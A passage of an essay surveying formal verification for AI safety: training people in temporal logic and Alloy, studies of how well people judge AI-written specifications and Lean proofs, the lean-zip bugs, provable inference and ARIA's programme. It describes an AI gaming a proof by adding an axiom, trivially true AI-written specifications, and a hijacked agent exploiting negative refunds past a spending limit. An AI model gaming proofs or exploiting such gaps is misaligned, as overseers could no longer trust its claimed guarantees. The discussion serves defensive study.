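*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website built on this idea. The tutor starts with a correct formula and produces wrong alternatives that each match a known misconception, for example by deleting an `always`. Someone who picks a wrong alternative sees a sequence of states that satisfies either that formula or the correct one, but not both. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor explains the misconception that seems to have caused them and sets more questions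 on it.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions and got 23% wrong. Forgetting that a formula needs `always` was again the most common problem, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. These figures show what users find hard but don't measure how much they learn. In their talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) asked whether people improve as they answer more questions, allowing for the difficulty of each formula. This measures learning better, but it still covers only multiple-choice exercises.

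### When the notation causes the mistake

Some of the errors came from the design of the language. The 57 students used a version of Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser automatically checks every small case of a design. In this version, the operator for the next state was called `after`. English speakers use "after" to connect two events, and some students did the same, writing `Red after (not Red)` to mean that the light goes off after being on.

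The tool treated a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted one student's answer as valid syntax when it should have rejected it. Read that way, the answer required a light to be on and off at the same moment. The instructor renamed the operator to `next_state` the next time the course ran. Alloy's governing board also agreed to treat a line break, but not a space, as "and", so that the students' version would produce an error. The redesign helps people who never take a class, whom a teacher's warning would not reach.

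Nelson, Greenman and colleagues (2024), in *Forge*, found similar traps in Alloy over years of teaching it. They consider it a very good language for experts and a better starting point for beginners than most tools, because it has a familiar syntax and works at the push of a button. But some of its cleverest features confuse learners. For example, Alloy lets users write `no` as shorthand for "there is no", and these two formulas look equivalent:

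```
no x, y: Person | pays[x, y]
no x: Person | no y: Person | pays[x, y]
```

In the first, there is no pair of people in which one pays the other, so nobody pays anybody. In the second, there is no person who pays nobody, so everybody pays somebody.

The dot in Alloy is another example. `p.father` looks like ordinary Java and gives the father of *p*, but the dot is a more general operation on relations, so `father.p` is also legal and gives everyone whose father is *p*. Experts find this useful, but one student wrote "What a travesty that would be" on learning that the reversed form was allowed.

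Krishnamurthi writes in the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London that designs experts value for their technical appeal may not help users, and that tools may even mislead them. The Forge team had this problem with one of its own designs. Its instructors drew custom pictures for a puzzle about ferrying goats and wolves across a river, but the pictures didn't show which goat was which, and some students called them "basically useless".

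### Teaching with a smaller language

Forge is a teaching variant of Alloy that introduces these features gradually. Students start with Froglet, a restricted language in which the dot only looks up a field, as it does in Java. They then move to a language with sets and relations, and finally to one with temporal logic. Each level has its own error messages. If a student asks for the population of a person, Froglet reports that there is no such field, while Alloy reports that a join "always yields an empty set", which a student who has never heard of a join won't understand.

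The evaluation covers 92 students in 2022 and 64 in 2023, in a course at Brown whose only prerequisite is an introductory programming class. Students worked in small groups and chose what to model. Of the 77 midterm projects, 59 used Froglet, on subjects including board games, fast-food orders and chemical reactions. By the end of the course, most groups were using the more powerful languages to model systems such as memory management and air traffic control.

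This is good evidence that people with little background can learn to build formal models of things that interest them. It doesn't show that they learn more with Forge than with Alloy, because the researchers didn't compare the two in parallel classes. They say only that, anecdotally, the midterm projects compared well with those from before Forge.

Some students were also still confused after the gradual approach. After almost two months of formal modelling, one student still thought of `next_state` as a function to call on a value, as in a program. In 43 of 77 survey responses from before the switch to relations in 2022, students asked for an error when a formula mixed up a single item and a set, as they would expect from a programming language. Programming experience makes formal tools easier to start using, but it also gives students wrong expectations.

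Krishnamurthi and Nelson argue in *Logic for Systems* that traditional courses suit perhaps 10% of students, those who resemble their professors. They designed their own course for the other 90%. It teaches almost no proof and starts from testing, which students already value. For instance, a student writes a test for a shortest-path program and finds that the test rejects a correct program because two paths are equally short. The student then has to write down what makes any answer correct, which is a specification.

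The course leaves out proofs because the examples that would fit are either not about computing or too simple to be interesting. Its instructors would rather have students check modest properties of realistic systems automatically, and they worry that too much emphasis on proof puts people off early. This is a sensible way to attract more students, but the course therefore provides little evidence about whether training could make ordinary engineers productive in Dafny or Lean.

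### From the classroom to work

To close the adoption gap, people have to use what they learned after the training ends. Most of the measurements stop earlier:

| Training | What the evidence covers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Forge at Brown | Projects and student surveys | Course |
| British module on agents | Answers to tests after lectures | Course |
| American embedded systems course | Answers to tests before and after a lecture | Course |
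| LTL tutor | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Online exercises |
| TLA+ at Amazon | Engineers' accounts of learning it and finding bugs | Work |

Teachers of other tools have also focused on the classroom. *Sharing and Learning Alloy on the Web* (2019) describes Alloy4Fun, a website that shows instructors their students' typical mistakes. Two Portuguese universities tried it in their courses.

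The Amazon engineers used their training at work, but nobody gave them the kind of test that exposed the "exactly once" mistake, so some of their specifications may have contained similar errors. The students took such tests, but the researchers didn't follow them into jobs. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether better test results lead to more use of the tools at work, or whether engineers who use them regularly lose their misconceptions.

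Anecdotes suggest that teaching can have lasting effects. One of the two Brown instructors overheard former students discussing a project for a distributed systems course and found that they were building formal models instead of programming. Donaldson first learned about formal methods from two lectures at the end of an undergraduate software course. He took a course on model checking the next year and then did a doctorate in the field. But he was drawn to mathematical precision from the start, so he probably belongs to the 10% who would have enjoyed a traditional course.

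None of these programmes was designed for AI safety researchers. The closest groups were the symposium participants and the students on the agents module, and both had chosen to work with temporal logic. A safety researcher who wants to specify an agent's behaviour may not have their background or a semester to acquire it.

### AI as a tutor

AI could make training much shorter by helping people when they get stuck, as it did when Donaldson learned Lean. However, he expects it to leave fewer people with deep expertise. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) presents a website that offers this kind of help to beginners. It runs five proof assistants, including Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, so learners don't have to install anything. Each comes with the same ten worked examples, so people can compare how to state and prove the same facts in different systems. An AI assistant can see the user's proof and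 the remaining goals, explain them, and propose changes for the user to accept or reject.

For example, a learner specifying a sorting function might require only that the output be in order, but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy that. The assistant explains that the output must also contain the same items as the input. This helps with the specification as well as the syntax, and the learner can apply the same reasoning to a payment service that meets its limit by refusing every request.

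Learners still have to know what the tool has established. ProofStudio's "Check" command accepts an unfinished proof if the user marks the gaps with a placeholder, such as `sorry` in Lean. Nagashima warns that accepting one of the AI's edits doesn't make it correct, so the user has to look for changes to the specification and rerun the proof assistant.

There is almost no evidence yet about how well people learn this way. One doctoral student with a background in mathematics has been using ProofStudio informally to learn Lean. Nagashima proposes a study in which learners would explain a specification and an intermediate goal, complete a missing step, and then compare the same example in another proof assistant. The explanations matter because an AI assistant could fill in the missing step for someone who understood nothing. A class would need more computing power, since the default setup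 on one server allows only four sessions at a time.

Prasad and colleagues are trying a different use of AI that requires less training for users. A language model proposes several LTL formulas for an English sentence, and a program finds a sequence of states that satisfies one formula but not another. If the sentence says that a light comes on "exactly once", the program might show the light coming on, going off and coming on again. The user says whether this matches the intended meaning, and the program discards the formulas that don't fit the answer. If none are left, it reports a problem instead of choosing the least bad one.

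They tested this with people who had essentially no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier studies as the candidate formulas. With three to nine candidates, the median participant had to judge 8 to 13 sequences. That is much less work than a course, but it has to be repeated for every new requirement, and it works only if one of the candidates is correct.

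## Whether people can direct and check proofs that AI writes

Even if AI writes every proof, someone still has to say what it should prove and then judge what it has proved. Choosing between candidate formulas is part of that job.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, welcomes a division of labour for proofs written in Lean, in which the kernel checks the proof and a person checks only that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is too long for most people to audit, but the theorem's statement is short. Miranda considers checking the statement far less work than checking the proof, but concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The argument therefore depends on people noticing when a statement is wrong.

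### Formalizing with and without AI

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) combines a controlled task with a survey. For the task, which ran from May to August 2025, seven people each received six mathematical problems with proofs in ordinary language. They had to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. All seven knew at least the basics of Lean. Three called themselves beginners, and four called themselves advanced or expert.

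Participants worked on three problems without AI in one week, and on the other three with any AI tools they liked in another week. The researchers randomised which week came first. Participants recorded their screens, which produced over 80 hours of video. Experienced Lean users on the research team marked an answer correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

Access to AI raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Problems took an estimated 7 minutes or so longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer, so the effect on time was unclear. Nobody solved the geometry problem, even with AI. Much of its difficulty was in proving that a certain point exists, which a mathematician would consider obvious.

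The researchers watched a sample of the recordings to see how people divided the work. Five participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Another left most of the work to AI and spent an hour on one problem, pasting it and then Lean's error messages into chatbots. In five minutes of that session, they asked for code eight times and accepted seven of the answers unchanged. The proof was correct but took about three times as long as average, and it was the participant's only correct answer. The participant had little experience with Lean or mathematics, so the difficulty may have led to the heavy reliance on AI rather than resulted from it.

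The seventh participant used nine tools during the study, choosing different ones to find lemmas, fill in routine code and rewrite proofs. On one problem, the participant collected suggestions from several tools, then deleted nearly everything and wrote a much simpler proof mostly unaided.

That problem asked for all solutions of 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15), which are the numbers of the form 5*n* + 2. Another participant proved that every solution has this form but not that every number of this form is a solution. Lean accepted the proof because the half the participant stated was true. Only a person comparing the participant's statement with the original question could see that the other half was missing.

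The survey followed in October and November 2025. Collins and colleagues kept 31 of 40 responses, dropping those from people who had no experience with formalization or gave no substantial answers. Of the 27 who described how they would like to work, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, while 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two thirds wanted to keep high-level control of the work, and another 15% never wanted to use AI. The main complaint about AI was that it was unreliable, even among people who used it often.

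The samples were small, and both parts of the study came before coding agents became popular. The Anthropic and Theorem study showed that AI can now write long proofs alone, so the way these participants divided the proof work is already out of date, but people still need to compare the statement with the question.

In a similar experiment with Dafny, reported in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students each did six tasks, some by hand and some with an AI tool that writes conditions and invariants. The tool substantially improved their success rate and speed. But each task came with test code that would verify only if the specification was correct, a safeguard that an engineer starting from an informal requirement doesn't have.

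### How well programmers spot a wrong specification

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions with postconditions that AI had written. The programmers had to assume that each function was correct and say whether the postcondition described it accurately. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5, and experience made no detectable difference.

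One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition did not remove repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the incorrect postcondition caught the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

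Plain-language comments explaining the postconditions did not help overall. Programmers did significantly worse with comments that left out one condition than with exact ones. They were also more confident with the incomplete comments than with no comment.

Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more people to think aloud. When participants decided that a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an example that violated it, most often to confirm a suspicion. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

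The incorrect postconditions in this study were too strict, since each rejected some correct result. A verifier often exposes this kind of mistake, because a correct program will fail the proof. A postcondition that is too weak is more dangerous, because many faulty programs pass along with the correct ones. The programmers also rated how fully each postcondition described its function. Among the correct postconditions, those that could detect more bugs were rated only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.18).

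People may not write specifications much better than AI does. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared the two on a set of programming problems. The human-written specifications passed a strict check on 30.5% of the problems, and the AI-written ones on 36%. The AI figure combines the best attempts of several models, so it overstates how well any single model did. People and AI also succeeded on largely different problems, which suggests that they could usefully check each other's work.

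Programmers judge AI-written code better when they can consider concrete examples. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several versions of a program and then looks for inputs that give different outputs. If the user wants a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every version that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and the developers were judging programs, not formal specifications. But TiCoder's questions are about single cases, so users don't have to work out what a formula implies for every possible list.

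Other studies have collected opinions about AI-written specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 people gave a tool's specifications good ratings for capturing what programs should do. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people reviewed specifications that AI had derived from food-safety regulations, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. Every reviewer criticised something, but we can't tell from the comments how many mistakes they missed. Since Kaufman and Murali found that confidence was barely related to accuracy, high ratings are weak evidence that a specification is right.

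### Two useless ways to respect a spending limit

If the payment service met its postcondition by refusing every request, the user would quickly notice that the agent could never buy anything.

Negative amounts cause a less obvious problem. In the original Dafny version, every request is a natural number, so it cannot be negative. Suppose the engineer wants to handle refunds and changes the requests and the total to ordinary integers. The code, postcondition and invariant stay the same, and Dafny still accepts the proof. With a limit of 10 and 6 already spent, a hijacked agent could now do this:

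| Request | Check | Recorded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −50, labelled as a refund | 6 − 50 = −44, which is within the limit | −44 |
| 54 | −44 + 54 = 10, which is within the limit | 10 |

The recorded total never exceeds 10, as the proof guarantees, but the user has paid 54 for a refund that may never arrive.

### Three ways to look for gaps

Lahiri recommends testing the specification before anyone writes the program. The engineer takes an input with its correct output and checks that the specification accepts that output and rejects altered ones. For example, if 6 has already been spent and one request for 3 arrives, the total should be 9. The specification `total <= limit` accepts 9, but it also accepts 6, the total if the service refuses the payment. This one test case shows that the specification would allow a service that refuses every payment.

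Expert readers can miss the same kind of gap. Lahiri describes an AI-written Dafny specification for finding the elements common to two lists, which reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but didn't require the result to include every common element, so an empty list always satisfied it. Automated tests with altered outputs revealed the omission. Tests can also catch errors that an AI reviewer misses. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an AI judge accepted 49 of 191 specifications that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong.

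Tests cover only the inputs that a person or program supplies. If every test uses a positive amount, none will reveal the false refund.

The engineer can also break the program on purpose and run the verifier again. For example, they could delete the loop from `Approve`, so that it returns the amount already spent. Dafny would still accept it, which shows that the specification is too weak. AI-written specifications often fail this kind of test. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on contracts that GPT-5 wrote for short Python functions. Of the contracts that raised no false alarms on correct code, only 39.5% rejected every broken variant.

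Testing a specification against deliberately broken versions of a program helps show which parts of the code the specification ignores, but it seldom reveals checks that the code lacks. For example, a tool that makes small changes to a payment service can remove its check against a payment limit, but not a check for negative amounts that nobody wrote. Some changes also leave the program acceptable, and someone has to recognise these as false alarms.

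The third method translates the specification back into plain language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this with two AI models. One model sees only the formal specification and describes what it guarantees. The other compares this description with the original requirement, without seeing the specification. Hiding the requirement from the first model matters because a model that has just read "sort this list" tends to describe any specification as sorting. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the requirement, the tool's detection of mismatches fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

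The test of Claimcheck covered 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The Dafny part included 182 mismatched pairs, and the verifier accepted the code in all of them. Claimcheck detected 94.5% of these mismatches and wrongly objected to about 8% of the matching pairs. In a variant where the comparing model could also see the formal statement, the weakest model improved by up to 27 points over a simple request to compare the two texts, while the strongest barely improved. The examples were short, and an AI model made every comparison, so the results don't show how well people would do with the same descriptions.

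For the payment service, the first model might write that the final total is at most the limit. If the requirement was "approve payments that fit within the limit and refuse the rest", the second model should notice that approval is missing. If the requirement was only "never exceed the limit", the two match and the tool finds nothing:

| Method | Does it reveal that the service may refuse everything? | Does it reveal the false refund? |
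|---|---|---|
| Test cases with altered outputs | Yes, with one affordable payment | Only if a test includes a negative amount |
| Deliberately broken programs | Yes, if one of them refuses everything | Not if the original has no check to remove |
| Plain-language restatement | Only if the requirement mentions approval | Only if the requirement mentions negative amounts |

Asking an AI for the specification several times and taking the most common answer is less reliable than it sounds, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. For one task, Dai and colleagues collected 30 specifications from the same model. The most common wrong one appeared eight times and the correct one five times, so this method would have chosen a wrong specification.

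One alternative is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages built from different pieces, and accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best rival method, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% on one benchmark and 43% on another. In one case, disagreement between the two versions also revealed that the original request was ambiguous. But if the request doesn't mention negative amounts, both versions may leave them out and still be equivalent.

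Once someone has found a gap, the best repair is often to state what the service must do as well as what it must never do. For example, the engineer could require it to approve everything whenever all the requests fit together:

if spent + sum(requests) ≤ limit, then total = spent + sum(requests)

A service that refuses everything fails this condition, and so does the version with negative amounts. Suppose the user has spent 6 and the agent requests 5 and then −5. Together the requests leave the total at 6, so the service should approve both. But it refuses the 5, because 11 is over the limit, then approves the −5 and ends at 1. Dafny would reject the proof, which would give the engineer a reason to think about refunds even if no one had suspected they were a problem. The specification still allows the service to refuse every affordable payment in a batch that contains one unaffordable request.

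### What the proofs of lean-zip did not cover

Even a well-chosen theorem leaves part of a real program unproved. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

for every *data* under 1 GB, decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

This requirement is natural and fits on one line. But it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

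kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had a Claude agent attack the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, almost 106 million runs in total. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

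One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and the archive reader used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for them and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requests memory for data, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number the runtime can represent, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into that space, which can overwrite other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

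More proof work could have covered the archive reader, and someone reading a list of lean-zip's theorems could have noticed that none of them did. The runtime fault was harder to foresee, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works. The result is still encouraging for verification, because the fuzzers found nothing wrong in the part that the agents had proved correct, even though zlib, the library that lean-zip imitates, has a long history of memory errors.

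### Four questions about a proof in Lean

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out four questions for judging such claims:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
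4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The post illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can compile without a proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would see the mistake. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

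Compiling a proof may need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. This qualifies Langley's point in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in theory, only the existence of an AI-written proof matters once the statement is correct. Langley acknowledges that complicated proofs can exhaust a computer's memory, and that people may have to organise a proof well if they want to repair it later.

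The third question is meant to catch a proof that adds its own assumptions. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI could "prove" the spending limit by adding an axiom that the total is always within it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a program called comparator. According to Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, the user gives comparator one file with the theorem to prove, another with the proposed solution, and a list of permitted axioms. This setup prevents the AI from replacing the theorem with an easier one without the user noticing.

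The fourth question has had a practical answer since August 2026, when Lean's developers dealt with kernel bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

Machines can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, which leaves the first to people. *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, shows how much can go wrong with that first question. The site checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages against all four questions. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, but all six kernels tested accepted every file. Even so, thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Because the site audited only itself, the results are little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

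### How much people would have to check

Keles accepts that nobody needs to review the proofs, but doubts that the rest is easy to check. A person also has to trust the definitions in the theorem, the mathematical model of the system and the prover itself. Because a proof covers every possible input, a mistake in any of these can undermine the whole result. A bug report concerns a single case that a person can reproduce, so Keles trusts bug reports more than announcements that someone has verified a system.

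Miranda agrees that people must understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but considers these much shorter than the proof. This is clearly true for the spending limit, but less clear for advanced mathematics. A Xena Project post describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Reviewers can also miss errors in much shorter texts. The programmers whom Kaufman and Murali tested missed half the errors in conditions of a line or two.

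Shared definitions could make Miranda's plan more practical. Experts have carefully checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so readers can rely on its definitions without inspecting them. If software engineers had an equally trusted library for payments or file formats, each new specification could be short. Miranda also thinks that most of what people care about, even love, can in principle be expressed mathematically, but defenders of provably safe AI have doubted that even a chatbot's safety can be expressed this way.

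Keles also worries about incentives. When a proof took years, researchers risked their reputations if they proved something trivial, and other experts examined their work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts can examine. Anyone can now publish a valid but trivial proof, such as one that a payment service never exceeds its limit, without mentioning that the service never makes any payments.

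Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and the assumptions they made, instead of calling whole systems verified. The developers of the payment service could say they proved that the recorded total stays within the limit, provided that no amount is negative and only one copy of the service runs at a time. A customer who read this could at least ask whether refunds are recorded as negative amounts, which the proof doesn't cover.

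## What AI developers can use now, and what would make more of it usable

In 2026, several groups applied formal methods to the software around AI models, much as an engineer might prove that a payment service stays within a spending limit. None tried to prove that a large language model behaves well. The safety implications of their results depend mostly on who wrote the specification and how closely it matches the running system.

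### Sixteen fixes to an agent kit

The best-known case is the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 model parts of it in Lean and TLA+ (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026, *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*). The work led to 16 fixes, which benefit anyone who builds an agent with the kit.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, treat the run as fully driven by the language model, so Claude presumably chose the properties as well as writing the models. They give two reasons why such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct.

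One reason is that Claude's model of the code is only its interpretation. It might leave out an error path, and the proofs would still pass. If an AI modelled the payment service's check and payment as a single step, a model checker would find no double payment, even though the real service could make one.

Tolmach and Klaus cite the SysMoBench benchmark as evidence that this happens. Its researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft implementation in etcd, a widely used database. Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data on several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across frontier models, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

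The other reason is that a theorem can be true but useless. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked an AI to formalise a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

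Cherny's post generated a lot of enthusiasm, and Wayne (2026) responded in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people need a property before they can verify it. TLA+ also can't express some properties. Mészáros and colleagues explain that it describes what happens in each run of a system, so it can't express that some future remains possible. For example, a developer might want to require that an agent never reaches a state from which the user has no way to regain control, which needs a different logic because it is a requirement about possible futures.

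Other developers can already try Cherny's method. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a free add-on for Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents, has the agent write a model of selected parts of a program, check it, and trace any counterexample back to lines of source code. In late November 2026 it had about 2,500 downloads a month, which is modest for an add-on that works with several leading coding tools.

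### Connecting the model to the code

Tolmach and Klaus would rather have an ordinary program translate the code into a formal model, using fixed rules based on a definition of the programming language. If a rule is wrong, developers can correct it once for every program. With Conejero, they applied this approach to cryptographic code in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026). Existing tools converted the Rust code into Lean, libraries of cryptographic definitions supplied the specifications, and AI wrote the proofs. People had therefore already settled the parts that an AI might get wrong without anyone noticing.

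Many programs have no such translator or library. Developers can instead run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, which takes less work. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), which Wayne co-wrote, describes a similar method for two widely used Raft libraries, one of them etcd's. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models from the code, and people reviewed the safety properties. The team then compared the models with what the libraries did during tests. Model checking, testing and attempts at proof each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team continued until it could prove the models correct and every test run agreed with them.

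This is much stronger evidence than a model that nobody has compared with the code. However, the proofs cover only the features the team chose to model, and the comparison covers only the runs the tests produced.

Proving a TLA+ model correct, instead of just model checking it, used to be rare. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, the model checker has 38 states to explore when three computers choose a leader, and more than a million when nine do. A proof can cover any number of computers, but someone has to find an invariant that every step preserves. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) reports how well AI writes such proofs for models of real systems and protocols. The best AI model completed 44.3% of the proofs on the benchmark's 70 hardest problems.

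### Proving which model answered

A developer who pays for a particular AI model usually can't tell whether that model produced the answers. A service that routes requests between models might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the text on its way back. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that addresses this problem.

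The provider first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic value that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then supplies a zkSNARK with each response, which is a short cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the response. Blockchains use the same kind of zero-knowledge proof. The specification is that the response is what this model computes from this prompt. The researchers could state it precisely because it doesn't depend on what the response means.

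A proof in Lean or Dafny covers every input to a program, while a zkSNARK covers a single computation, so the provider has to produce a new one for every response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a response that normally takes 10 seconds of computing would need roughly 12 to 16 minutes. This is still a large improvement if the figures are comparable, because *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best earlier systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

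Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help with internal security and with verifying compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. For example, a company that had promised to deploy only an externally tested model could prove that its responses came from that model. But a manipulative response from that model would also get a valid proof. The cryptographic code also has to be correct, since a mistake might let a provider forge a proof. Conventional formal verification could help rule out such mistakes.

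### Proving the software that serves a model

Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland have begun a project called Keystone, which aims to verify the serving software itself against the function that defines a model's next token. Few large programs have such a clean specification, because most have accumulated features and exceptions that nobody has fully written down.

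The code is far more complicated than the function, because it has to be fast. One common optimisation is prefix caching, in which the server stores its intermediate results for the start of a request and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Another is continuous batching, in which the server processes many customers' requests together and adds new ones as others finish.

If a bug makes the server reuse stored results from the wrong customer's prompt, the reply might reveal something from that prompt. The specification rules this out without mentioning privacy, because the correct next token depends only on the weights and the text of the customer's own conversation. Such failures to keep customers' data separate are one of Donaldson's main concerns.

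He is also worried about attacks that stop the service from responding. These need a separate requirement, because a server that never replies never returns a wrong token. The function doesn't specify how long a reply should take. If cached prompts get faster replies, a customer could work out from the timing that someone else recently sent the same text.

Computers round the results of most arithmetic with fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Batching can change that order, so the team will also have to keep the order constant or decide how far the server's results may differ from those of the exact function.

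Unlike FlashProve, a finished Keystone proof would add no overhead to each response, because one proof would cover every run of the program. But customers would have to trust that the provider was running the verified program. FlashProve is meant to remove the need for that trust, so a provider might eventually want both.

### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme in the UK, funds Keystone through a 2026 call for cybersecurity projects. Dalrymple launched the programme and Ammann now directs it. Both helped write the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which uses world models and bounds on harm. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in physical settings with quantitative safety guarantees.

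ARIA has since cancelled the planned second round of funding for those applications and now focuses on formal verification tools and their use in cybersecurity. It says it made the change because AI advanced faster than it had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The new targets also tend to have clearer specifications than harm to people does, though ARIA doesn't give this as a reason.

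In its call, ARIA asked which security-critical systems are the most ambitious that people can verify today. It divided applicants into "blue teams", which would build and verify components, and a "red team", which would attack them. The red team is sensible because the faults in lean-zip were all in parts that its proofs didn't cover. The call's premise, as Donaldson quotes it, is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker will reject any bad proof that an AI writes.

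ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It asked the teams for components good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. The projects are too new to show whether this is feasible.

Public money could also help with an incentive problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that everyone who uses an open-source library would benefit from a proof about it, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers. Better tools would reduce that cost, but the maintainers would still bear most of it.

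### From a travel budget to a blocked booking

A developer who can't prove that an agent will follow instructions can still restrict the agent's actions. The usual commercial tool is a policy engine, a program that checks each of the agent's requests against written rules and allows or refuses it. Amazon's AgentCore service, for example, can apply rules written in Cedar to an agent's tool calls.

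Such rules are easy to write when each request can be judged separately. A rule that no payment may exceed 10 is simple, but it would let an agent spend 12 in four payments of 3. To limit total spending, the engine needs a reliable record of what the agent has already spent. Whoever writes the rules also has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm.

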